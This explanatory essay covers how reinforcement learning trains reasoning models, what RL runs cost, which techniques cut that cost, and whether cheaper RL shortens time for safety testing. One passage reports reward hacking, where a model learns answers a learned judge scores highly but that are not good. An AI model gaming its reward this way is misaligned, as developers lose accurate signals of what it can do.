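# Cheaper reinforcement learning for reasoning models: its effect on AI progress and on safety planning

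## How reasoning models are trained and what "cheaper" can mean

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers build one in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. In the second, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software scores the attempts and adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring ones more likely. RL was a small final step a few years ago, but by late 2026 it had become one of the largest uses of computing power at the leading laboratories.

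Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from reinforcement learning with less computation. This matters for AI safety planning because a lab that can train a stronger model sooner may leave itself, and everyone else, less time to test it.

### The two stages

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor. This is equivalent to training a predictor, because a program that predicts the next word well needs little extra information to reconstruct a text. In his account, most of what developers do afterwards harnesses the intelligence that pretraining has already produced.

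Pretraining is measured by pretraining loss, which is the model's error in predicting text it has not seen (technically, the logarithm of its perplexity). Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on RL, which makes it useful for telling the two stages apart. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss. Yet Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a capability index that combines results from many benchmarks. Lorica credits RL with much of the difference. Some of it may also come from the longer time o3 spends on each answer.

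After pretraining, a model only continues text. If someone types in an exam question, the model may answer it or may write three more exam questions, since both are plausible continuations. RL starts from a model like this, or from one that has already had some training in following instructions.

### One problem through a training step

In *Lecture 5* of his course on the training that follows pretraining, Lambert uses the example of adding up all the prime numbers less than 20, which gives 77. An RL step on this problem goes roughly as follows.

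The software sends the question to the model sixteen times. The model picks each word partly at random, so the sixteen attempts differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. One lists 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 and adds them correctly. Another leaves out 2 and gets 75, and a third counts 1 as a prime and gets 78.

A short program then finds the final answer in each rollout and compares it with 77, without anyone reading the working. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

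Suppose four of the sixteen rollouts are correct. The average reward is 4/16 = 0.25, so each correct rollout scores 0.75 above the average and each wrong one 0.25 below it. The software then makes very small changes to the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the text of the correct rollouts becomes slightly more probable and the text of the wrong ones slightly less. It repeats this process with the next batch of problems.

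The Chinese company DeepSeek used this way of scoring each attempt against its own group in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its formula also rescales the differences and limits how far any one step can move the model. The training run for an experimental model, R1-Zero, lasted 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over the run, some tens of thousands of words long. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

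If all sixteen rollouts are right, or all sixteen are wrong, each one scores exactly the group average and the model learns nothing from the problem, but the developer has still paid for the computation. Many developers therefore test their problems beforehand and, as Lambert reports, keep those that the model solves about 20 to 80% of the time. This also helps explain why RL for reasoning took off when it did. A weak pretrained model almost never produces a right answer, so there is nothing to reinforce. Lambert cites several sources suggesting that the method became workable only with the pretrained models of about 2024 onwards.

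This kind of reward, which a program computes by checking the result, is called a verifiable reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which Lambert also worked on. Earlier RL for chatbots used a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's choices to predict which answers they tend to prefer. A reward model may be the only option for requests such as "explain opportunity cost", which have no single correct answer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a checking function for mathematics and for instructions that a program can check. The same approach suits programming, where software can run the model's code against tests.

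DeepSeek avoided learned judges on reasoning tasks because in long runs the model learns to give answers that the judge scores highly but that are not good, a problem known as reward hacking, and because retraining the judge takes extra computation. By 2026, however, developers were combining checked answers with written marking schemes and with other language models acting as graders, partly because many of the tasks they now want models to do, such as research or long office assignments, have no answer key.

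### Chain of thought, and two places to spend compute

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes between the question and the final answer. In the primes problem, it is the list of primes and the running total. A harder problem may take thousands of words, with false starts and corrections.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by rewarding only correct answers and a layout that kept the working separate from the answer. It gave the model no examples of good reasoning. The working still grew longer during training, and the model began to check its steps and try other approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" in the middle of solutions rose suddenly. The working grew because longer working was more likely to end in a correct answer, and RL reinforces whatever comes before a correct answer.

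Writing at length before answering helps a language model because it does a limited amount of calculation for each word it produces. A model that writes five hundred words first does far more calculation than one that must answer at once, and it can read its own intermediate results as it goes. A developer can use more compute (the number of arithmetic operations that the hardware performs) once, in training, to get a better model. Whoever runs the finished model can also use more compute on each answer, by letting the model write for longer or try several times.

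OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced o1 that September, showed that the model's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more RL and with more time spent on each answer. On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. Taking the most common answer out of 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83% without further training.

OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1 and hid the model's raw chains of thought from users. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a detailed account of how to train a reasoning model, and other groups soon reproduced the basic method. RL compute budgets then rose quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that RL compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

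*Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces a chart from the research firm SemiAnalysis in which pretraining falls from 67% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to an estimated 7% in late 2026. Over the same period, RL and the other training that follows pretraining rise from 5% to 55%. These are outside estimates, and total compute has grown enormously, so pretraining's smaller share does not mean that pretraining runs have shrunk. The shift does make the same percentage saving on RL worth far more to a laboratory than it was in 2024.

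### Three meanings of "cheaper"

Announcements of a cheaper training method can mean quite different things. Suppose a laboratory's current recipe reaches 60% on a mathematics test after 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour).

A new recipe might reach the same 60% after 50,000 GPU-hours. The lab saves money and perhaps a few weeks, but the resulting model is no better than the one it could already make.

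Or the new recipe might use the full 100,000 GPU-hours and produce a stronger model that scores 70%. This can happen for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. The old recipe may still have been improving when the compute ran out, in which case a faster recipe gets further with the same compute. Or the old recipe may have been close to its ceiling, the score that an RL run approaches as its compute grows without limit, and the new one has a higher ceiling. Khatri and colleagues found changes of both kinds. Rearranging the work so that chips spent less time idle brought a model to about the same ceiling sooner. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 52% of the test problems to 61%.

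The third meaning concerns who can afford the training. If a result that used to cost $10 million now costs $500,000, a university or a start-up can afford it, even if nothing changes at the richest laboratories. That depends on the total cost, including chips, engineers and training tasks. The total cost of matching last year's model can fall while the cost of training a competitive one rises, and a statement about the cost of RL could refer to either. Lambert warned in November 2026 that complete training of the kind that the leading laboratories do after pretraining is "rapidly becoming less accessible" because of the resources it needs.

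### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Researchers usually measure the first kind of saving as algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) defines a method as twice as good as another if it gets the same result with half the compute.

Effective compute is the compute budget multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a recipe from the reference year needs 100 units of compute to score 60% and a newer one needs 25, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold. A laboratory that still spends 100 units then has an effective compute of 100 × 4 = 400, so its model should be about as good as one trained with the old recipe on 400 units. If the laboratory also triples its budget, effective compute is 300 × 4 = 1,200. This twelvefold increase may raise the score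 by only a few points, depending on how much extra compute still improves the model.

The best-known estimate of the pace comes from Ho and colleagues, who analyzed more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, which amounts to an eightfold gain over two years. Their 95% confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to two-year gains of roughly 28-fold down to threefold. They measured only pretraining and deliberately left out improvements made after it, so their figure cannot be used as an estimate of the pace of savings in RL.

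Efficiency gains do not always carry over from one scale to another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a decade of improvements on small models and found a combined gain of only about eightfold over an older type of network, far less than the estimates for large models. Most of the progress at large scale came from a few design changes whose advantage grows with compute. A gain measured on a small model may therefore understate what a large laboratory would get, though with other methods it may overstate it.

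RL also makes efficiency gains harder to measure because a recipe's scores can level off at a ceiling. If the old recipe has a ceiling of 52% and the new one reaches 55%, no amount of compute would let the old recipe match the new one, so the efficiency gain has no finite value. Effective compute is a good measure while both recipes are still improving towards scores that either could reach, but not near a ceiling.

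### From a cheaper run to a shorter safety window

The argument that cheaper RL leaves less time for safety testing depends on a chain of five claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. The compute needed for a given RL result keeps falling. This would fail if savings measured on small models disappeared on large ones, or if they held only for mathematics problems with tidy answers and not for the long tasks on which laboratories now train.

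2. Laboratories use the saving to do more RL, or better RL. They might instead move the freed chips to serving customers. Or something other than compute might hold RL back, such as a shortage of good training tasks. Less arithmetic in the model also does not shorten the time that a slow software test takes to run.

3. Capabilities then rise sooner than they otherwise would. The claim breaks if extra RL mostly pushes against a ceiling, or if recent progress came mainly from somewhere else. There is a serious rival explanation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years 2022 to 2025. On the other side, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared reasoning models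 that anyone can download. Among models with equally good pretraining, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the leading edge of such models. That leaves considerable room for RL, although Ivanov doubts that the figure transfers directly to the closed models of the largest laboratories.

4. Stronger models arrive at shorter intervals, or comparable ones spread to more developers. Faster arrival would not follow if release dates depended mainly on pretraining runs, deliveries of chips or business calendars. Wider spread would not follow if the full cost of a competitive model outran the savings, as Lambert's warning suggests it might. Spread does not need the third claim, since more developers could reach an existing level of capability even if the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, moved no faster.

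5. Safety testing gets less time as a result. It would not if laboratories fixed a testing period and held each model back until the period ended, or if testing itself sped up as much as training. Cheaper RL could even help a little here. Kaplan includes honesty and harmlessness among the things that the RL stage teaches, so a saving can also go into making a model safer before the testers see it. They would still need time to find out whether that had worked.

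## What a reinforcement-learning run costs and how the cost is cut

Most of the direct cost of an RL run is chip time, and a short formula gives a first estimate of it. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The arithmetic in a run is:

operations = steps × rollouts per step × tokens per rollout × operations per token

Generating one token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, because each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. Training on that token takes about 6N: 2N to run the model over the text again, 2N to pass the error signal back through its layers, and 2N to work out how each parameter should change. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) uses the same accounting and gets a total of 8N operations per token.

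Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 48 problems per step, with 16 attempts at each, or 768 rollouts. The model could think for up to 12,288 tokens per rollout. If every rollout runs to 12,000 tokens, one step produces about 9.2 million tokens. At 8 operations per parameter, each token takes 64 billion operations, so the step takes about 5.9 × 10^17 operations.

To turn operations into chip time, divide by the speed that the chips actually reach:

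GPU-hours = operations ÷ (operations per hour at full speed × fraction of full speed achieved)

Nvidia's H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At full speed, one H100 would finish the step in about ten minutes, and 1,000 such steps would take about 164 GPU-hours. If the chips average a tenth of full speed, the same run takes 1,640 GPU-hours. A developer can therefore save a great deal by keeping the chips busier, without reducing the number of operations.

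The formula omits the extra computation for attention to earlier text, which grows with the text's length. It also omits any other models that grade the rollouts and the computers that run software tests. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only the parameters in use. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

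### Why generation takes most of the time

Generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations in this example, but it usually takes up most of the training time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that, in training on checkable problems, generation took 81% of the time in a typical step for an 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model.

During training, a chip can process thousands of tokens at once because the whole text already exists. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. Generating many rollouts at the same time lets one fetch serve all of them. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) found that with a 7-billion-parameter model on one H100, tokens per second rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous rollouts,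 up to about 128.

But rollouts differ greatly in length. The larger *CantoneseLLM v2* model's rollouts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the clock time. As the short rollouts finish, the chip does the same fetching for fewer of them. Chips that have finished their share sit idle, because the update cannot start until the last rollout is finished. Adding chips helps little, since each one then has fewer rollouts to process in parallel.

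Tasks that involve other software add more waiting. Patel and AJ (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most practice environments run on separate servers without AI chips, and that a task such as operating a computer can take hours.

### What published runs have cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, or 101,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. That figure appears to be a ratio of GPU-hours, since Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates that pretraining took 2.66 million H800-hours. Reinforcement learning's share of actual operations was probably smaller, because pretraining keeps chips busier. If we assume that R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens, the formula gives about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, or 3 to 4% of what the chips could have done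 at full speed in that time.

*DeepSeek-R1* lists costs of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. The total of $294,000 assumes that an H800 rents for $2 an hour. It excludes the pretrained model that both models started from, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $5.3 million at the same hourly price. It also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model on other chips.

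The $294,000 also excludes staff, failed ideas and the purchase of hardware. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* raised the same objection to an earlier figure of about $6 million for the pretrained model, and estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. The $294,000 is best read as the cost of repeating the successful runs for someone who already has the pretrained model, the problems and a working recipe.

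Academic and small-company runs are much smaller. *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The main RL stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took 1,697 GPU-hours for its two models combined, compared with 327 for all their other training. Failed attempts took another 775 GPU-hours, which most published figures leave out.

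*RubricEM* (2026) describes a 20-day run that used 10,368 H100-hours, which would cost about $21,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price. Its reward came from a commercial language model that wrote a marking scheme for each question and then scored every rollout, with 288 calls per batch. After a week, the team cut the number of chips from 32 to 16 because the commercial service could not keep up. More efficient training code would have done little to shorten the remaining 13 days.

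### Dropping the critic

The RL method that developers long used for chatbots, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the model. This network, the critic, reads a rollout up to some point and predicts the final reward. In its simplest form, PPO compares the actual reward r with that prediction:

A_t = r − V(s_t)

Here s_t is the text before token t, V(s_t) is the critic's prediction, and A_t is the token's advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers the token's probability. Suppose a model is adding up the primes below 20. The critic predicts 0.25 at the start and 0.8 once the model has listed all eight primes correctly. If the model then adds them incorrectly and gets a reward of 0, the tokens after the list get an advantage of −0.8 and the opening tokens get −0.25, so the update penalizes the tokens near the mistake more strongly.

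DeepSeek's method of scoring each rollout against its own group is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), and it needs no critic:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

With four correct rollouts out of sixteen, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of a correct rollout gets an advantage of about 1.73, and every token of a wrong rollout gets about −0.58, even the tokens where its reasoning was still correct.

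Removing the critic saves memory and reduces the operations per token. Training a critic as large as the model would add roughly 6N operations per token to the 8N. The saving in chip time is proportionally smaller, because generating text takes most of the time and the critic generates none.

The saving is more likely to be worthwhile when each update uses many rollouts. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs. Most runs used small simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum, and 96 trained language models on mathematics or command-line tasks. PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew.

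In the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update matched GRPO with 512, and used about 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the methods scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other, and GRPO used 18 to 29% less compute. PPO's critic therefore reduced compute only with the smaller numbers of rollouts. The comparison used one training run per setting and a 4-billion-parameter model, so the exact number of rollouts at which GRPO becomes more efficient may differ for larger models.

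The explanation has to do with noise and bias. An update based on a few rollouts points in a partly random direction. A critic reduces this randomness, especially if PPO lets its later predictions stand in for the final result, but the critic's own errors then tilt the update. Wei and colleagues describe the expected match between an update and the ideal direction (1 is perfect) as approximately:

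c ÷ √(1 + ν/B)

B is the number of rollouts in the update, ν measures the noise, and c is the best match the method could reach with unlimited rollouts. Suppose PPO has c = 0.9 and ν = 1,000, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 128 rollouts, PPO scores about 0.30 and GRPO about 0.18. With 16,384, PPO scores about 0.87 and GRPO about 0.90. GRPO overtakes PPO because extra rollouts average out GRPO's noise but cannot remove PPO's bias.

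Longer tasks favour the critic, because a single reward at the end gives less information about each of the many actions that led to it. In the pendulum task, GRPO needed 4 rollouts per update to overtake the PPO version that relied most on its critic when an attempt lasted 5 actions, and 65,536 when it lasted 200. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) also found that methods without a critic fell behind PPO on long control tasks. This matters for the laboratories, whose training tasks are getting longer. In 2025, Patel and AJ expected the large laboratories to keep using their own private versions of PPO. One compromise is to use several small critics, as in *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, which reports better results than ordinary PPO on models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

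### Overlapping generation and training

PipelineRL cuts idle time by dividing the chips into two groups that work at the same time. The first group generates rollouts, starting a new one whenever one finishes. The second trains the model as soon as enough finished rollouts have arrived. After each update, the first group pauses briefly to load the new parameters, then continues its unfinished rollouts. The beginning of a rollout may therefore come from an older version of the model than the end.

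Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 17,000 mathematics problems with 128 H100 chips, 48 for generation and 80 for training. The model reached the same average reward about twice as fast as with the usual method of alternating between generation and training. The speedup is approximate because they estimated the usual method's speed from tests on fewer chips instead of running it in full. It comes from running the chips closer to full speed, with the same number of operations per token.

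When generation and training run at the same time, the model has already been updated by the time a rollout reaches the training chips, and learning from an older version's output is less reliable. Doubling the number of chips, with everything else the same, doubles the age of the oldest tokens. *Li²SAO* (2026) notes that a large lag can destabilize training, so developers limit it. *Motif 3* (2026) allows rollouts to be at most one update old, whereas Khatri and colleagues got their best results with a limit of eight. Beyond some point, a developer can keep more chips busy only by training on older data, from which the model learns less.

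### Skipping problems that teach nothing

As a model improves, more problems have rollouts that all earn the same reward and so teach it nothing. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, the chance that sixteen rollouts are all correct is 0.95^16, or 44%. At a 99% solve rate, the chance is 85%. Without some kind of selection, a successful run therefore wastes a growing share of its compute.

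The simplest remedy is to leave such groups out of the update. Khatri and colleagues did this and got a better final score. But it can save at most the training compute, because the model has already generated the rollouts. Some recipes then draw new problems until the batch is full again, which requires more generation. The filter also does not suit every recipe. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied it to the extra terms that keep a model's output varied and close to its starting point. Training became steadier but performance suffered, so they left the filter out.

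Choosing problems before generation saves more compute. Khatri and colleagues tracked how often the model solved each problem and permanently dropped any that it solved at least 90% of the time. The model then generated no more rollouts for those problems, and dropping them also improved the final score in their tests. The method depends on a good supply of harder problems.

Testing problems beforehand also takes compute. Patel and AJ discuss a training stage for Alibaba's Qwen models that used fewer than 4,000 problems, but finding suitable problems requires a model to attempt many candidates repeatedly. A paper that counts only the final run leaves out that compute.

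### Lower numerical precision

Chips can store and multiply numbers in 8 bits instead of 16. This halves the memory the parameters take up and speeds up both the arithmetic and fetching data from memory, without changing the number of operations.

In the Nvidia report *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 8-bit numbers to generate rollouts and kept 16-bit numbers for training. Generation became 10 to 20% faster for an 8-billion-parameter model and 30 to 50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The larger model gained more partly because the freed memory let the chips generate more rollouts at once.

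However, rounding makes the model that writes the rollouts slightly different from the model being trained, which then learns from text it might not have written itself. In the test with the smaller model, accuracy dropped noticeably until Qiu and colleagues reweighted each token by how likely the unrounded model was to produce it. They also kept the last layer at higher precision, which Khatri and colleagues had found useful.

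Using 8 bits for training as well saves more but makes the run harder to keep stable. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found that such runs went well for about 100 steps, after which a growing share of the model's answers turned into garbled text. They traced the problem to a limit on updates in PPO and GRPO, which stop lowering a token's probability once it has fallen by about 20% in one round. Rounding errors made many tokens appear to have passed this limit when they had not, so the update failed to penalize the garbled answers and they became more common.

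The remedy recalculates the limit every 20 steps with a 16-bit check. This restored accuracy to about the 16-bit level on models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and training ran up to 1.5 times as fast as in 16 bits. Half of the nominal saving can therefore depend on a detail that shows up only a hundred steps into a run, when it is expensive to discover.

### Training small adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains small additional matrices, called adapters. Training still requires running the model and passing the error signal back, but the software no longer computes a change for each original parameter, so the total falls from 6N to a little over 4N operations per token. Hugging Face's guide *LoRA Without Regret* gives a similar figure, about 67% of the compute of full training. The guide is based on research by Thinking Machines Lab,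 which found that a well-configured LoRA can match full training.

Generation still uses 2N, so total RL compute falls only from 8N to about 6N. The percentage saving in time is smaller still. If training takes 20% of a run's time, cutting training time by a third shortens the run by about 7%.

If LoRA learns more slowly than full training, the extra steps can cancel even that saving. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) compared the two on a 0.6-billion-parameter model, with one run per setting. LoRA needed 13% more steps with larger adapters and 56% more with smaller ones, and reduced total compute by only 15% and 5%, respectively. Extra steps would add more compute in RL, where every step needs new rollouts. At 6N per token, a LoRA run with 56% more steps would use more compute than full training at 8N.

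LoRA's larger benefit is that it saves memory. In *SRPO* (2026), it reached 97.8% of full training's accuracy on the AIME mathematics exam with about a third of the memory, which lets a developer use fewer or cheaper chips. RL seems to suit small adapters. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per rollout, so the adapter may have little to store. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) uses extremely small adapters and finds that larger models need smaller updates.

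Models with equal test scores can still differ, however. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods change a model's parameters in structurally different ways. It is still unclear whether adapters would be enough for the very long and varied RL runs at the largest laboratories.

### Distillation from a stronger model

A developer can avoid most of the RL by training a smaller model to imitate the written solutions of a stronger one. *DeepSeek-R1* describes six smaller models trained for two or three passes over about 800,000 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens per pass. At 6N operations per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model this way takes between 4 × 10^20 and 6 × 10^20 operations, about as many as 700 to 1,050 of the RL steps in the example above. By comparison, R1-Zero's run had 10,400 steps on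 a far larger model.

The chips also stay busy, because the student model trains on existing text instead of generating its own. DeepSeek used about 5,000 GPU-hours to create the examples and trained all six student models on the same set.

Distillation requires a teacher model, and someone must first pay for that model's RL training. It is therefore mainly a cheap way to copy an existing ability. A frontier laboratory has no stronger outside model to imitate, but it can still distil its own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

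### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer also has to decide how to spend a given amount of compute. Cheng and colleagues divided the total number of rollouts into three factors:

total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × steps

Researchers used about 120,000 GPU-hours to test different combinations of settings on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the compute budget and then levelled off. Scores rose quickly and then stalled when there were few rollouts per problem, but rose more slowly and for longer when there were many. In one set of tests, 512 rollouts per problem worked best at high budgets, and raising the number to 2,048 brought no further gain.

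The number of rollouts per problem matters when problems are hard. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, 16 rollouts have about a 3% chance of including a correct one to reinforce, and 512 have about a 64% chance. On easier problems, the extra rollouts mainly make the model more consistent. Khatri and colleagues saw almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per problem when they kept the total per step fixed, but they tested a much narrower range. A recipe that looks economical in a small trial may therefore be wrong for a large run.

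Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, counted the compute used to calculate rewards as part of the total. With rewards from simple rules, their best runs on a 3-billion-parameter model used about 72% of the compute to update the model. With a 7-billion-parameter judge that scored the reasoning step by step, that share was about 44%. They attribute the drop to the compute used by the judge and warn against concluding that such training needs less updating.

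The basic formula gives similar numbers. A 3-billion-parameter model requires 24 billion operations per token, of which 18 billion (75%) are for training. Adding a 7-billion-parameter judge that reads every token requires another 14 billion, which lowers the training share to 47%. As laboratories move to tasks that no simple program can check, judges like this will account for more of the computation, and savings on the model being trained will reduce the total by a smaller percentage.

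Wilhelm and Kao also found that the best division of the budget depended on the model's size and the test used to judge the result. A larger model does more arithmetic per token, so the same budget covers fewer rollouts and updates. Their runs used only two rollouts per problem and one family of small models, so a large laboratory cannot use the percentages as a guide.

### Whether the savings multiply

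In theory, savings on different parts of the formula multiply, so halving both the number of steps and the operations per token would cut the total to a quarter. Published speed-ups seldom multiply this way, because many apply to only one part of the work.

Suppose a run takes 100 hours, 80 for generation and 20 for training. If lower precision makes generation 1.3 times as fast and LoRA makes training 1.5 times as fast, generation takes 61.5 hours and training takes 13.3. The total is about 75 hours, so the run is 1.34 times as fast. Multiplying the two speed-ups would give 1.95, which is too high because each applies to only one part of the run.

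Some savings also worsen the same problem, a mismatch between the model being trained and the version that wrote its training text. PipelineRL trains the model on text from slightly older versions of itself, and low precision trains it on text from a slightly different version. A run can tolerate only so much mismatch, so a developer who uses both may have to limit each more strictly. The critic's main advantage is that it allows small batches of rollouts, but small batches make it harder to keep many chips busy.

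Khatri and colleagues ran the best direct test. They combined their preferred choices in one recipe, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. The full recipe came out slightly ahead overall. Most reversals left the final score about the same but made learning somewhat slower. More precise arithmetic in the last layer had helped a lot when they added it to a basic recipe, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. It still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. The separate gains in the literature therefore overlap, and multiplying them together would overstate how much cheaper RL has become.

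## Whether a saving raises the final score or only reaches it sooner

A training recipe that makes a model learn twice as fast helps a developer a great deal while the model is still improving quickly, but very little once it has almost stopped improving. To tell which case applies, the developer needs to know what score the run would reach if it continued for much longer. Khatri and colleagues developed a way to estimate this from the first part of a run.

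### A curve with a ceiling

They describe a model's score R after C GPU-hours of RL as:

R = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R0 is the starting score and A is the ceiling. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises around that point. On a chart with a logarithmic compute scale, the curve looks like a stretched S. B and Cmid affect only how soon the model approaches A. The formula applies to one model and one set of training problems, so changing either gives a new curve.

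The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured the model's average success over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held out of training. They first tried changes one at a time on a basic recipe, usually for about 4,000 GPU-hours, then combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL.

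To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run and let the run continue to 100,000. The later scores closely followed the prediction, levelling off near the fitted ceiling of 0.645. A power law, the type of curve researchers normally use for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which would mean the model eventually solved every problem. The fitted ceiling varied by up to 0.015 across three repeats of one recipe, so the researchers treat differences below about 0.02 as noise.

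### What halving the cost buys

Suppose a recipe has R0 = 0.20, A = 0.61, B = 1.5 and Cmid = 4,000 GPU-hours. A new method halves Cmid to 2,000 and changes nothing else. After 4,000 GPU-hours, the old recipe scores 0.20 + 0.41 ÷ 2 = 0.405. With the new method, the recipe scores 0.20 + 0.41 ÷ (1 + 0.5^1.5) = 0.503.

| GPU-hours | Score with Cmid = 4,000 | Score with Cmid = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.6% | 30.7% |
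| 4,000 | 40.5% | 50.3% |
| 16,000 | 56.4% | 59.3% |
| 64,000 | 60.4% | 60.8% |

The same saving adds almost ten points at 4,000 GPU-hours but less than half a point at 64,000. Compute enters the formula only through the ratio Cmid/C, so halving Cmid has the same effect as doubling the compute budget. This doubles algorithmic efficiency at every score below the ceiling, but the number of points gained depends on how far the score is below the ceiling.

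By contrast, the saving in chip time grows as the score approaches the ceiling. The new recipe saves 2,000 GPU-hours in reaching 40.5%. To reach 60%, just below the ceiling, it needs about 23,000 GPU-hours, while the old recipe needs about 47,000. A developer near the ceiling therefore gets practically the same model with about half the chip time. A saving matters most for the pace of progress when scores are far below the ceiling.

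Raising the ceiling, A, improves the score more as compute increases. If a method lifts A from 0.61 to 0.645 but leaves Cmid at 4,000 GPU-hours, it adds less than two percentage points at 4,000 GPU-hours and more than three at 64,000.

### Which changes move the ceiling

Most of the techniques that Khatri and colleagues tried, such as rescaling the rewards differently or penalizing long answers, changed how fast the score rose but hardly moved its ceiling. Two changes to the basic recipe moved the ceiling a lot. One of them, the more precise arithmetic in the last layer, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

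The other was the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, loosens the limit that PPO and GRPO place on updates. It caps the weight of a token that has reached the limit, but the model still learns from that token. With the basic recipe, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.

Within the full ScaleRL recipe, however, neither the choice of loss function nor the more precise arithmetic made much difference to the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling. This is probably because the basic recipe had faults that made it level off early, and any one of several repairs could fix most of the damage. The basic recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, so its ceiling of 0.52 is extrapolated from a short and troubled run, and probably reflects a limit of the recipe rather than the model. A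 laboratory whose recipe already works well is likely to see fewer gains of this kind.

With ScaleRL, the ceiling rose when the researchers did more work per step or started from a stronger model:

| Setting | Ceiling (A) | Cmid in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Same model, answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Same model, 2,048 rollouts per update instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
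| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

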